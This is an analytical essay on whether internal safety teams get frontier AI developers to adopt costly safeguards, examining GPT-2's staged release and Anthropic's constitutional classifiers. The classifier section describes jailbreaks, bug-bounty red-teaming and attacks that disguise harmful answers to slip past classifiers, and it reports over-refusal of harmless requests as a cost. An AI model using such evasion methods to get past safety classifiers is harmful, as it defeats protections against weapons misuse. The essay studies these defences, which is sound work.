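# Costly safeguards that internal safety teams got frontier AI developers to adopt

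## The claim that insiders win only cheap concessions, and what would refute it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers, capital and researchers. An internal safety team is a group of employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of their own company's models. They test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a network, study whether it might deceive its operators, and propose safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as a filter on the model's answers, a security control, a restriction on who may use the model, a delay or a cancelled release.

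A common view is that internal safety teams win only the concessions that cost their employer little. Possible counterexamples include OpenAI's staged release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, Anthropic's activation of stronger safeguards in May 2025, and releases and training runs that developers withheld or postponed. Whether any of these cases refutes the view depends on exactly how the view is stated.

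Most frontier developers also have a safety framework, a written policy that ties specified model capabilities to specified safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, explained it in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. A framework has the form "if our model can do X, we will do Y". For instance, if a model can help a random person make a bioweapon, the company will try to make it hard for users to trick the model into ignoring its restrictions. If a model can do AI research on its own, the company must be able to argue publicly that it has contained the risk of the model seeking power. If the company can't, it hopes to pause. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety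 Framework.

Karnofsky says that he and his collaborators never meant these documents as promises to stop whatever the circumstances, though many outsiders have read them that way. Their original materials allowed a developer to go ahead without the required protections if its competitors were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, so long as it was open about what it was doing. A framework can still help a safety team, because it makes the argument over safeguards happen earlier. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team (one that studies the internal workings of models) at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he thinks of frameworks as creating "managed crises". When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for offensive cyber capability, people at the company worked on mitigations before the model had reached the level that would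 require them. So when a developer adopts a safeguard because its framework requires one, the credit, if any staff deserve it, may belong to those who argued over the threshold a year or two earlier.

### The claim in its strongest form

The pessimistic argument starts from competition. A developer that spends three months on a safeguard ships three months later, and its rivals do not wait. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, put the sceptic's case in terms of the "safety tax", the field's name for what a developer gives up for safety. Building the best models is already hard, and it is harder for a company that makes sacrifices its competitors avoid. A company may therefore hire many worried people with excellent intentions and still direct most of its resources at keeping up. Karnofsky called this a completely legitimate concern that he still has. When Wiblin suggested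 that in a couple of years Anthropic might be putting close to all its resources into the race, Karnofsky called that a very strong possibility, though he added that one company might equally pull far ahead of the rest.

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes between "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race". A developer that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety and still be level with its nearest rival, while a developer with no lead falls behind from the first week. On this picture, the size of the lead limits what a safety team can hope to win, and in a close race the lead is small.

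Competition may not always punish restraint, even when nobody has a lead. In an example of Carlsmith's, two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them puts the risk of human extinction at 50 per cent if it builds first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the rival is rushing, that country has a strong argument for rushing too. But if it thinks the risk falls to 10 per cent when neither rushes, then rushing against a rival who holds back adds 40 percentage points of risk, and it may well prefer to hold back as well. This is closer to a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate so long as the other does, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith notes that the model breaks down if some players do not believe in the risk, and Karnofsky thinks the AI industry has plenty of those. He expects that Anthropic's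 competitors would be delighted if it announced that it was slowing down. The premise that competition punishes restraint therefore depends on what executives expect their rivals to do, and it holds where they expect them to press on.

Competition would matter less if safety staff could veto a release, but usually they only advise and someone else decides. Nanda writes that in any organisation of more than about a thousand people, managers delegate most decisions but pass important or disputed ones up to someone senior enough to settle them. A costly safeguard is nearly always both, so the decision goes to an executive who is also responsible for revenue. That executive can overrule the safety team or, in the longer run, hire a more agreeable one.

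In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of the safety research group Redwood Research gives the most pessimistic account of working under these conditions. He imagines a developer in a great hurry that pays lip service to AI risk. Ten of its employees take seriously the danger of models working against their makers, but the company does not. It gives its staff some freedom, but the ten have almost no political capital and can only make themselves easier to tolerate than to fire. Their safeguards must therefore be cheap, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. The safeguards must also barely affect anyone else's work, because colleagues whose work gets harder will have them rolled back.

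Some readers of the post found even this too hopeful. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's workflow unchanged, and guessed that such a team would get 0.3 per cent of compute. He made an exception for monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact, which would disturb people only a little. If he is right, the ten cannot get much done unless someone else in the company accepts some disruption.

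Together, these premises imply the strong claim that any safeguard adopted through internal advocacy has a low safety tax. If the tax were higher, an executive would refuse the safeguard, colleagues would undo it, or the company would lose ground in the market.

People who accept the premises are easier to find than people who accept the conclusion. Shlegeris describes one kind of company that he thinks it is important to plan for, and does not say that every developer is like that. Wiblin was voicing a sceptic's doubts for the sake of an interview. Nanda comes closest to stating the strong claim plainly, but as a view he used to hold and now calls "incredibly wrong". He assumed that if a measure would make the company money, somebody was already doing it, and that if it would not, probably nobody would let it happen, which left a safety team with little to do.

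Nanda says that companies are not efficient markets on the inside, because nobody's job is to look for neglected improvements, least of all in safety, and people who build machine-learning systems tend to fix today's problems and leave next year's. Many measures that nobody minds, or that people would even welcome, therefore happen late or never unless a safety team makes them happen. This is good evidence that insiders change outcomes, but it doesn't refute the claim that they win only concessions that demand little of the company. Safety teams could still lose whenever someone objects.

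### The weak claim and the strong claim

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the weak claim that insiders usually win cheap measures with the strong claim that they win only cheap measures.

The weak claim is about frequency, and there are good reasons to believe it. One is the resistance that Shlegeris describes. Another is that safety staff often make their measures cheap on purpose. Karnofsky's strategy for Anthropic is to put a lot of work into a safeguard at the start, until it is cheap enough that other companies will adopt it too. He compares this to solar power, which became competitive after years of subsidised research. We would expect a record full of cheap safeguards from a powerless team, but also from an influential team that had followed Karnofsky's advice, so an observer can't tell from the record alone which kind of team produced it.

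The strong claim is universal, so one sound counterexample refutes it. If safety staff at a developer got forty-nine cheap measures and one expensive one adopted, the strong claim would be false of that developer, though the weak claim would still hold. Challenging the weak claim would require a count of everything safety staff had proposed, including the costs and the refusals, and no developer publishes such a count.

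After one good counterexample, a defender of the strong claim might retreat to the much weaker claim that insiders never win anything that would make the company lose its place at the frontier. This claim is weaker because a safeguard can be very expensive and still leave a company at the frontier. It may be true. Karnofsky himself says that it would be the wrong call for Anthropic to give up that place if others were going ahead.

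### What a counterexample has to show

A case refutes the strong claim if it meets four conditions:

1. The developer adopted the safeguard.
2. Its gross cost was material.
3. Its net cost was positive.
4. The developer would not have adopted it without internal advocacy.

A safeguard is adopted once it takes effect. A promise to devote resources to safety is a concession but not yet adoption, because the company can withdraw it before spending anything.

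Gross cost is what the developer gives up to adopt a safeguard. A safeguard can use compute, as when a second model reads every conversation. It can reduce revenue, most plainly when a product comes out late or never. It can take time, such as a month of extra testing before the next training run. It can occupy staff who would otherwise have worked on the product. It can also lower product quality, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests will also block some harmless ones. These losses can overlap. A late release takes time and reduces revenue because of the delay, so an accurate estimate counts that loss only once.

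Nanda's account of how techniques get into a finished model fits most of this list. He says the people who decide ask whether a technique works, how it affects the model's performance, how much it adds to the expense of running the model, and how hard it is to build in. The last of these surprises researchers, because a mathematically trivial change may mean altering code that many other teams depend on, and each of those teams then has to check whether the change breaks anything. Revenue lost by withholding a model may well be the largest cost, but Nanda doesn't mention it, presumably because he was discussing techniques and not whether to release a model at all.

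"Material" needs a threshold, especially if the commenter from Google is right that no useful measure is entirely free. A reasonable threshold is a cost large enough to give someone responsible for a budget, schedule or product good reason to say no. This depends on the size of the company, because a million dollars of compute is a serious expense for a small laboratory but negligible for a large one.

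A safeguard's net cost is its gross cost minus what the developer gains from it, such as reputation, recruits, customers or lower legal risk. These gains can be large. Karnofsky argues that many of Anthropic's best people work there because they want to pay the safety tax, so paying it helps the company hire, and hiring well gives it the slack to pay. If he is right, some safeguards that look like sacrifices are more like spending on recruitment.

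The strong claim can be tested only if some of the reasons for adopting a safeguard don't count as gains. Executives who adopt a safeguard have presumably decided that, all things considered, they would rather have it than not. If everything that moved them counts as a gain, including relief at no longer having to argue with the safety team, then no safeguard that a developer freely adopts can have a positive net cost, and the strong claim is true by definition. The gains therefore have to exclude peace with the safeguard's advocates and the reduction in danger to the public, which is the safeguard's purpose rather than a benefit to the company. What remains is commercial advantage in a broad sense.

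The fourth condition concerns how much internal advocacy changed what the developer did. Executives' own safety views do not count as internal advocacy, because a chief executive who wanted a filter from the beginning has not conceded anything. Anthropic may have the most safeguards, but it is an awkward place to look for counterexamples because the people who run it also care about the risks.

Three hypothetical safeguards, each with a gross cost of 100 in some common unit, illustrate how the conditions work together.

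| Safeguard | Gross cost | Gain | Net cost | Without staff pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | 100 | 120 | −20 | Not adopted |
| Filter | 100 | 30 | 70 | Adopted anyway |
| Delayed release | 100 | 30 | 70 | Not adopted |

The audit leaves the company 20 better off because it brings so much good publicity. The safety team may deserve thanks for seeing this first, but it didn't get the company to give up anything on balance. The filter leaves the company 70 worse off, but the chief executive wanted it anyway, so the team contributed nothing. The delay also leaves the company 70 worse off, and the company accepted it only because staff pressed for it, so it is the one safeguard of the three that refutes the strong claim.

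A safety team will seldom be responsible for all or none of a safeguard. Suppose the company would have built a weaker filter on its own, with a gross cost of 40 and a gain of 25, for a net cost of 15, and the safety team persuaded it to build the full version, with a net cost of 70. The team then added 60 in gross cost and 5 in gain, for a net cost of 55. That addition can pass the test even though the company would have adopted some filter anyway. The same reasoning applies if staff extend a delay from two weeks to three months.

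A safeguard's costs and gains can look different after it is adopted than they did before. The strong claim is about what executives will agree to, so it should be judged by the costs and gains they expected when they decided. If everybody expected a safeguard to cost 100 and bring in 30, it was an expensive thing to ask for, even if it later made the company famous.

### Why good evidence is scarce

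Two problems recur in almost every case. The first is that developers report their own sacrifices. When a company announces a delay for safety, part of the benefit to its reputation comes from the announcement itself, and that benefit grows the more painful the delay sounds. Outsiders rarely have the internal figures to check the company's account.

Insiders can also have reason to understate what a safeguard costs, for instance if they hope other companies will copy it. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that what Anthropic does about chemical and biological weapons is "not exorbitantly hard to do or exorbitantly expensive", which, taken at face value, would count against treating those measures as a great concession. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. He may be right, but an insider's estimate, whether high or low, needs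 support from a measurement that somebody else could repeat. The gains are even harder to measure. Karnofsky gave no figure for the talent that safety work attracts to Anthropic, and a researcher who takes a job there will have had several reasons.

The second problem is that internal arguments seldom reach the public, which undermines the fourth condition most. Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes the terms on which he was joining Anthropic. He may write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, but he needs the company's approval for public writing specifically about his work there. He expected to have access to confidential information, and he acknowledged that informal social pressure can also affect what an employee says. Even under these fairly liberal terms, an employee could not publish an account of a dispute over his own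 work without the company's approval.

Staff equity also makes the strong claim harder to assess. Carlsmith recognised that equity in the company might make him less inclined to push for things that hurt its commercial success. A reader who commented on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why people who help judge whether a model is safe should stand to lose large sums if they find that it is not. Equity gives safety staff a reason not to ask for costly safeguards, so a shortage of costly concessions might mean that few were requested. It also gives those who did ask, and lost, a reason to keep quiet about it.

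Members of a safety team know what they asked for and what the company then did, but even candid members may not know what the executives would have done if nobody had asked. The executives discussed that several levels above them, and people naturally credit their own memos with decisions that followed. Documents from before the decision are better evidence if they show which way the executives were leaning. An executive's statement that she had meant to go ahead until the safety team talked her out of it would be stronger evidence than any number of statements from the team.

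## GPT-2's staged release in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that encode what a model has learned), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

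OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Laboratories normally released a new language model and its code along with the paper. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

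Over the next nine months OpenAI published the larger models one at a time.

| 2019 | Parameters in the newly released model | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.)

This is a staged release, in which a developer publishes a model in steps and watches for harm between them. OpenAI only began to use the term in May. In February it had promised to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, but it hadn't said it would ever release the larger models. MIT Technology Review described the May announcement as a revised stance, though by November OpenAI was writing of its "original staged release plan". So in February, the people who wanted the model withheld got OpenAI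 to withhold it with no end date. Nobody at OpenAI could have known then that this would last nine months, so a fair estimate of what the company agreed to give up has to allow for a longer delay.

### What OpenAI did with the nine months

Most of what we know about this period comes from *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Nine of its fifteen authors worked at OpenAI, so this is largely the company's own account.

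OpenAI gave four outside institutions access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise the output after somebody had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of texts). Each arrangement took a lot of negotiation, and every additional partner made a leak more likely. OpenAI also chose the partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 academic report, later recommended that a neutral third party choose who gets early access, because outside researchers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

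The Cornell researchers, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, first gave GPT-2 the opening of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. They chose the most readable results and asked people to judge them. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group found the GPT-2 articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *Times* articles. Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a script screened out obvious flaws and no human chose the samples, because a propagandist producing text in bulk would not select them by hand. Readers gave the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

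That last gap, 0.19 points, made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. But the gap was small partly because OpenAI had already published other versions of the model. The gap between the full model and the one released in May was 0.84 points. Any staged release has this effect, because each step raises the baseline for judging the next one.

OpenAI also tried to build software to tell GPT-2's writing from a human's. Its first and simplest detector was right 88 per cent of the time on the smallest model's output but only 74 per cent on the largest model's, where guessing would score 50. A better detector, built by fine-tuning another language model, reached about 95 per cent on the full model. OpenAI judged this too low for the detector to work alone. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website came from a machine and the detector were wrong 5 per cent of the time on both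 kinds, it would catch 95 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six would be false. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time.

The most worrying findings came from Middlebury, where researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing, including the manifestos of white supremacist killers and speeches by the leader of the Islamic State. They found that the resulting models could generate ideologically consistent propaganda, and that an existing detector missed most of it.

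Meanwhile, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Its staff found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, most of whom didn't understand the technology, but no code or other sign that they were misusing it. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring would miss a capable state agency, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

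None of this research appears to have changed the schedule. In August OpenAI planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse gave it a reason not to. The Middlebury results could have been such a reason, but OpenAI released the model in November. Other groups had released larger language models by then, and OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

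### Replication by others

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model and hoped only to limit how many did so at first. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Solaiman and colleagues still complained that they could find out little about the progress of other replication efforts, because laboratories don't share unpublished work.

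The delay depended on restraint by people outside OpenAI. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his own replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model that August, partly to prove it could be done.

Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic, revisited the decision in 2024 in issue 375 of his newsletter *Import AI*. He wrote that the slow release seemed to have spurred others to build and publish comparable models. He suspects there would have been fewer replications if OpenAI had simply released the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. His three examples are the Brown model, Salesforce's CTRL, and GROVER, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes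 and detects fake news.

Only the Brown model clearly supports Clark. The 2019 report describes the GROVER team as taking a similarly cautious approach, with its own incremental release, and Salesforce published an analysis of the social effects of such models alongside CTRL. People whose main purpose was to show that caution was silly would not have taken these steps. Clark may still be right about the general mood, but he offers the idea only as a suspicion.

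Clark's other criticisms are stronger. He thinks OpenAI predicted the right kinds of misuse but expected them too soon. Everything on its list did happen, but mostly with much better systems released years later, and so far with less effect than he and his colleagues had feared. They had also asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, though few organisations had comparable skills. Misuse spread once anyone could use such a model through a simple website, and people mass-producing low-quality text to make money, which OpenAI hadn't listed, proved the most disruptive use. Clark also regrets that OpenAI made several claims without experiments to support them, though it did compare synthetic and real news articles, which he thinks helped.

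Clark also cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, which he doubles to be conservative. He reckons that by 2024 the same job cost $250, or $500 if doubled. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20. Clark concludes that nobody can control a technology whose price falls more than a hundredfold in five years. This is a good argument against trying to keep a model secret for ever, but a weaker one against a nine-month delay, which OpenAI meant to give other people time to prepare.

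### Who wanted the model withheld

Seven people wrote the February announcement: Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Miles Brundage and Ilya Sutskever. Clark and Brundage worked on policy. Radford and Wu had helped build the model. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, helped lead its research. Greg Brockman, another co-founder of OpenAI, commented on drafts.

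Brundage's role is the best documented. In Weights & Biases' *An Interview With Miles Brundage From OpenAI*, the interviewer credits him with helping to devise the release strategy, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, describes him as intimately involved in the discussions. He became more prominent during the year. He is listed sixth on the February announcement, first on the May update, and second, after Irene Solaiman, on the 2019 report, which lists authors in order of contribution. Most likely, researchers, managers and policy staff made the first decision together, and the policy staff then turned it into a programme.

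This doesn't show that Clark, Brundage or Amodei talked a reluctant company into it. Authorship of an announcement is weak evidence that someone argued for its contents, and Clark's essay describes the decision throughout as something "we" did. Neither OpenAI's posts nor Clark's essay mentions anyone inside the company who objected, though someone may have. A record of dissent would show that somebody at OpenAI thought the delay was expensive.

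OpenAI also predicted in its Charter, published nearly a year before it announced GPT-2, that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future. Some of the credit for withholding GPT-2 may belong to whoever argued for including this prediction, just as those who argue for a safety framework may deserve some credit for later decisions made under it.

More recently, OpenAI and Brundage have disagreed about the reasons for the staged release. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, a 2025 post, OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks) to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice by treating current systems with "outsized caution", and OpenAI cites GPT-2 as an example. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version of the passage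 that called the caution "disproportionate". Brundage replied that none of the reasoning behind GPT-2's release had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

Brundage had firsthand knowledge of the decision, but he was also defending his own work. The February announcement supports his account, since the dangers it describes are fake news, impersonation and spam, none of which requires a sudden jump in capability.

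### What the delay cost and what it brought in

OpenAI sold no product built on GPT-2, so the delay cost it no revenue. The delay also wasted very little compute. If the estimate Clark cites is roughly right, OpenAI would have lost only about $50,000 of training even if the delay had made the model worthless.

Staff time probably cost more. Nine OpenAI employees co-wrote the 2019 report, and they or their colleagues also negotiated with partners, built detectors, watched forums, briefed companies and activists, and spoke at conferences and to Congress. OpenAI never published how many hours this took. But if those nine people had spent only a tenth of their time on it for nine months, that would come to about eight months of one person's work. At AI researchers' salaries, that alone would cost more than training the model. However, several of the nine were policy staff whom OpenAI employed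 to do this kind of work.

OpenAI also gave up some of the advantage of being first, though less than the nine-month delay might suggest. It had secured the scientific credit by publishing its paper in February, but it lost the chance to be the first to release a model of that size to the public. Even so, developers built writing tools, chatbots and a code-completion program on the smaller versions of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the largest.

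The largest cost was probably lost goodwill. Clark recalls that the approach was "extremely unpopular". Some people thought it an offensive departure from academic norms and from the openness that the company's name promised, while others saw young people making confident claims about a world they didn't understand. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. Some of the reaction was milder. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by the machine-learning group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made the case for release on the view that this side had received little thoughtful input, but stopped short of claiming to know the answer.

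In return OpenAI, which Clark describes as relatively obscure at the time, got a great deal of attention. Within months it was testifying to Congress about synthetic media and working with the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body, on norms for publishing research. Hugging Face, a company that builds tools for language models, decided against releasing some of its own larger models, and OpenAI could point to that and to GROVER as signs that others were adopting its approach. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the GPT-2 release had caused debate but that some still recommended staged release. OpenAI also tried to use its caution to recruit. It ended the February announcement by inviting applications from people excited about building language models and thinking through their policy implications, and ended the November one in much the same way. How many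 people applied for that reason is unknown.

### The publicity objection

Some critics argued in 2019 that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 purely for attention, since calling a model too dangerous to release advertises how powerful it is. Nolan recalls that OpenAI gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration while it withheld the model. That looked bad, since OpenAI didn't announce its scheme for sharing the larger models with outside researchers until May.

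If OpenAI had wanted only headlines, it had them by the end of February and had no need to spend the rest of the year on legal agreements and detection research, or to announce that it might be wrong. It had also predicted in its Charter that it would publish less. Brundage adds that OpenAI shared lessons at each step and that many security experts thanked it for its caution.

These replies are fairly persuasive about motive. But the cost to OpenAI depends more on what it could expect to gain, and a company that arranges demonstrations for journalists expects coverage, which can benefit it even if its motives are sincere. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk of misuse on the forums they monitored to media attention after the first release, which is some evidence of how far the coverage reached.

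### Whether the case refutes the strong claim

Of the four conditions a counterexample has to meet, adoption is the easiest to establish here, because OpenAI clearly withheld the model. The evidence for advocacy is also stronger than the thin record of who argued for what might suggest. Clark describes the standard process at the time as releasing the paper, code and model together, so somebody at OpenAI must have argued for departing from it. But at least two of the likely advocates, Amodei and Sutskever, helped run OpenAI, so their views don't count as internal advocacy. It is impossible to say how much Clark and Brundage added without a record of what the others would have done.

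This example is weakest on cost. The staged release delayed no product, and the money involved was trivial even for a small laboratory. It is even less clear that OpenAI bore a net cost, because the attention was probably worth more to the company than the staff time and goodwill it lost. Nobody has measured these gains or losses, but the cost looks too small for GPT-2 to refute the strong claim. The models that developers have withheld more recently are worth far more.

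Researchers kept cooperating with OpenAI in 2019, which suggests that the staged release didn't lose the company much goodwill. Four institutions signed up as partners, more than five groups that had replicated the model agreed to talk to the company, and Leahy, who had a replica ready to publish, kept it to himself. This weakens the argument that OpenAI made a serious sacrifice for a company of its size by losing goodwill, since goodwill was most of what a research laboratory had at the time.

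## Experiments on what deployment classifiers cost

Anthropic has measured some of the drawbacks of deployment classifiers, whereas OpenAI never measured what it gave up by holding back GPT-2. A deployment classifier is a model that screens what users send to a deployed model and what they get back, and blocks a defined class of harmful content. Its main drawbacks are the computing power it uses and over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Anthropic published figures for both in January 2025 and January 2026.

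Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around this training. The most worrying are universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct answers at many steps and usually can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten won't help them much.

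### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow. In the chemical weapons version, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes school chemistry, cleaning products and the chemistry of baking. It also includes some plainly harmful subjects, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content and the main model's training has to handle other harms.

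To create training examples, the researchers then have a language model with no refusal training write questions and answers for every category on both lists. They translate and reword these examples and wrap some in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content when it is disguised. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new examples without collecting any by hand.

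They use this material to train two classifiers, both of them language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. It can't reverse that decision later, so what matters is the highest estimate so far:

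score after token *t* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

Suppose the estimates for four successive tokens are 0.05, 0.10, 0.62 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops at the third token, even though the estimate drops at the fourth. With a threshold of 0.7, the user sees all four. A lower threshold therefore stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on over-refusal, then looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On one public collection of chatbot conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate for multi-turn queries by at most half a percentage point.

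### The 2025 experiments

The researchers first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, they invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a single strategy that got all ten answered. Unlike real attackers, they knew how the system worked and got some feedback on their attempts. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the attackers spent 4,720 hours trying to break the system, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on hours the attackers reported.

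None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Nine reports gave that much detail on more than six questions. However, the prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for deployment.

The researchers then built new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, with a much longer allowed list and more training data. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without these classifiers on automatically generated attacks, including kinds absent from the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also raised the cost of inference (running the trained model for users) by 23.7 per cent.

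This was a controlled comparison, but the headline figures come from different systems. People attacked the prototype, while software generated the attacks on the improved version. The 0.38-point figure also covers only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied their improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, it wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of real traffic, more than four times as much.

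The 23.7 per cent is an estimate based on Anthropic's public prices and counts from Claude.ai's traffic. An outsider could repeat the arithmetic but not the counts. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, inputs averaged 19,323 tokens and outputs 607. Each classifier reads only its own side of the exchange, so about 97 per cent of the added cost comes from the input classifier, a fairly capable model reading prompts that were nearly all harmless.

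### A cheaper design

Sharma and colleagues presented their classifiers as practical to deploy. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the same system. The two papers share fifteen authors, who may have learned more in the meantime, but researchers also find it easier to call a safeguard expensive once they have a cheaper one to offer.

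Further attacks had shown that judging questions and answers separately left a weakness, since an attacker could have the model disguise an answer so that it looked innocent when read without the question. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. This made serious vulnerabilities less than half as frequent, but the classifiers needed 50 per cent more computing power.

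They then split the work into two stages. A model about a third the size of the main classifier screened every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, roughly 10 per cent, to the larger classifier. The small model could raise many false alarms because each one led only to a second check. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The two-stage design accounts for only part of the saving, since the updated larger classifier was about three times cheaper even on its own. OpenAI had also used a two-stage system in 2025, with a cheap filter for biology topics followed by a more expensive check.

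The last change was to replace the small model with a linear probe. When Claude writes text, it produces many internal numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. This takes almost no extra computation, because Claude has already computed the activations. Using one of Google's open models as an example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier, and whether the system blocks an exchange then depends on a weighted average of the two scores.

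| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it let attackers get reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system but no universal jailbreak. That is encouraging, though experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

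Over-refusal fell much less than computing use. The last-generation system in the 2026 comparison refused 0.073 per cent of real traffic, so the drop to 0.05 per cent was about a third. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87 per cent drop, measured from 0.38 per cent. The probe raised refusals slightly compared with the cascade before it.

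### What a developer would pay

Anthropic puts the new system's overhead at roughly 1 per cent on Claude Opus 4 traffic. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year on inference before adding classifiers, running them on all its traffic would cost $237 million a year at the 2025 overhead of 23.7 per cent and $10 million at 1 per cent.

The two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The first is relative to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second to that of Opus 4, which is more expensive, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage. But the relative costs in the 2026 paper give a similar answer, since 3.5 per cent of $237 million is about $8 million.

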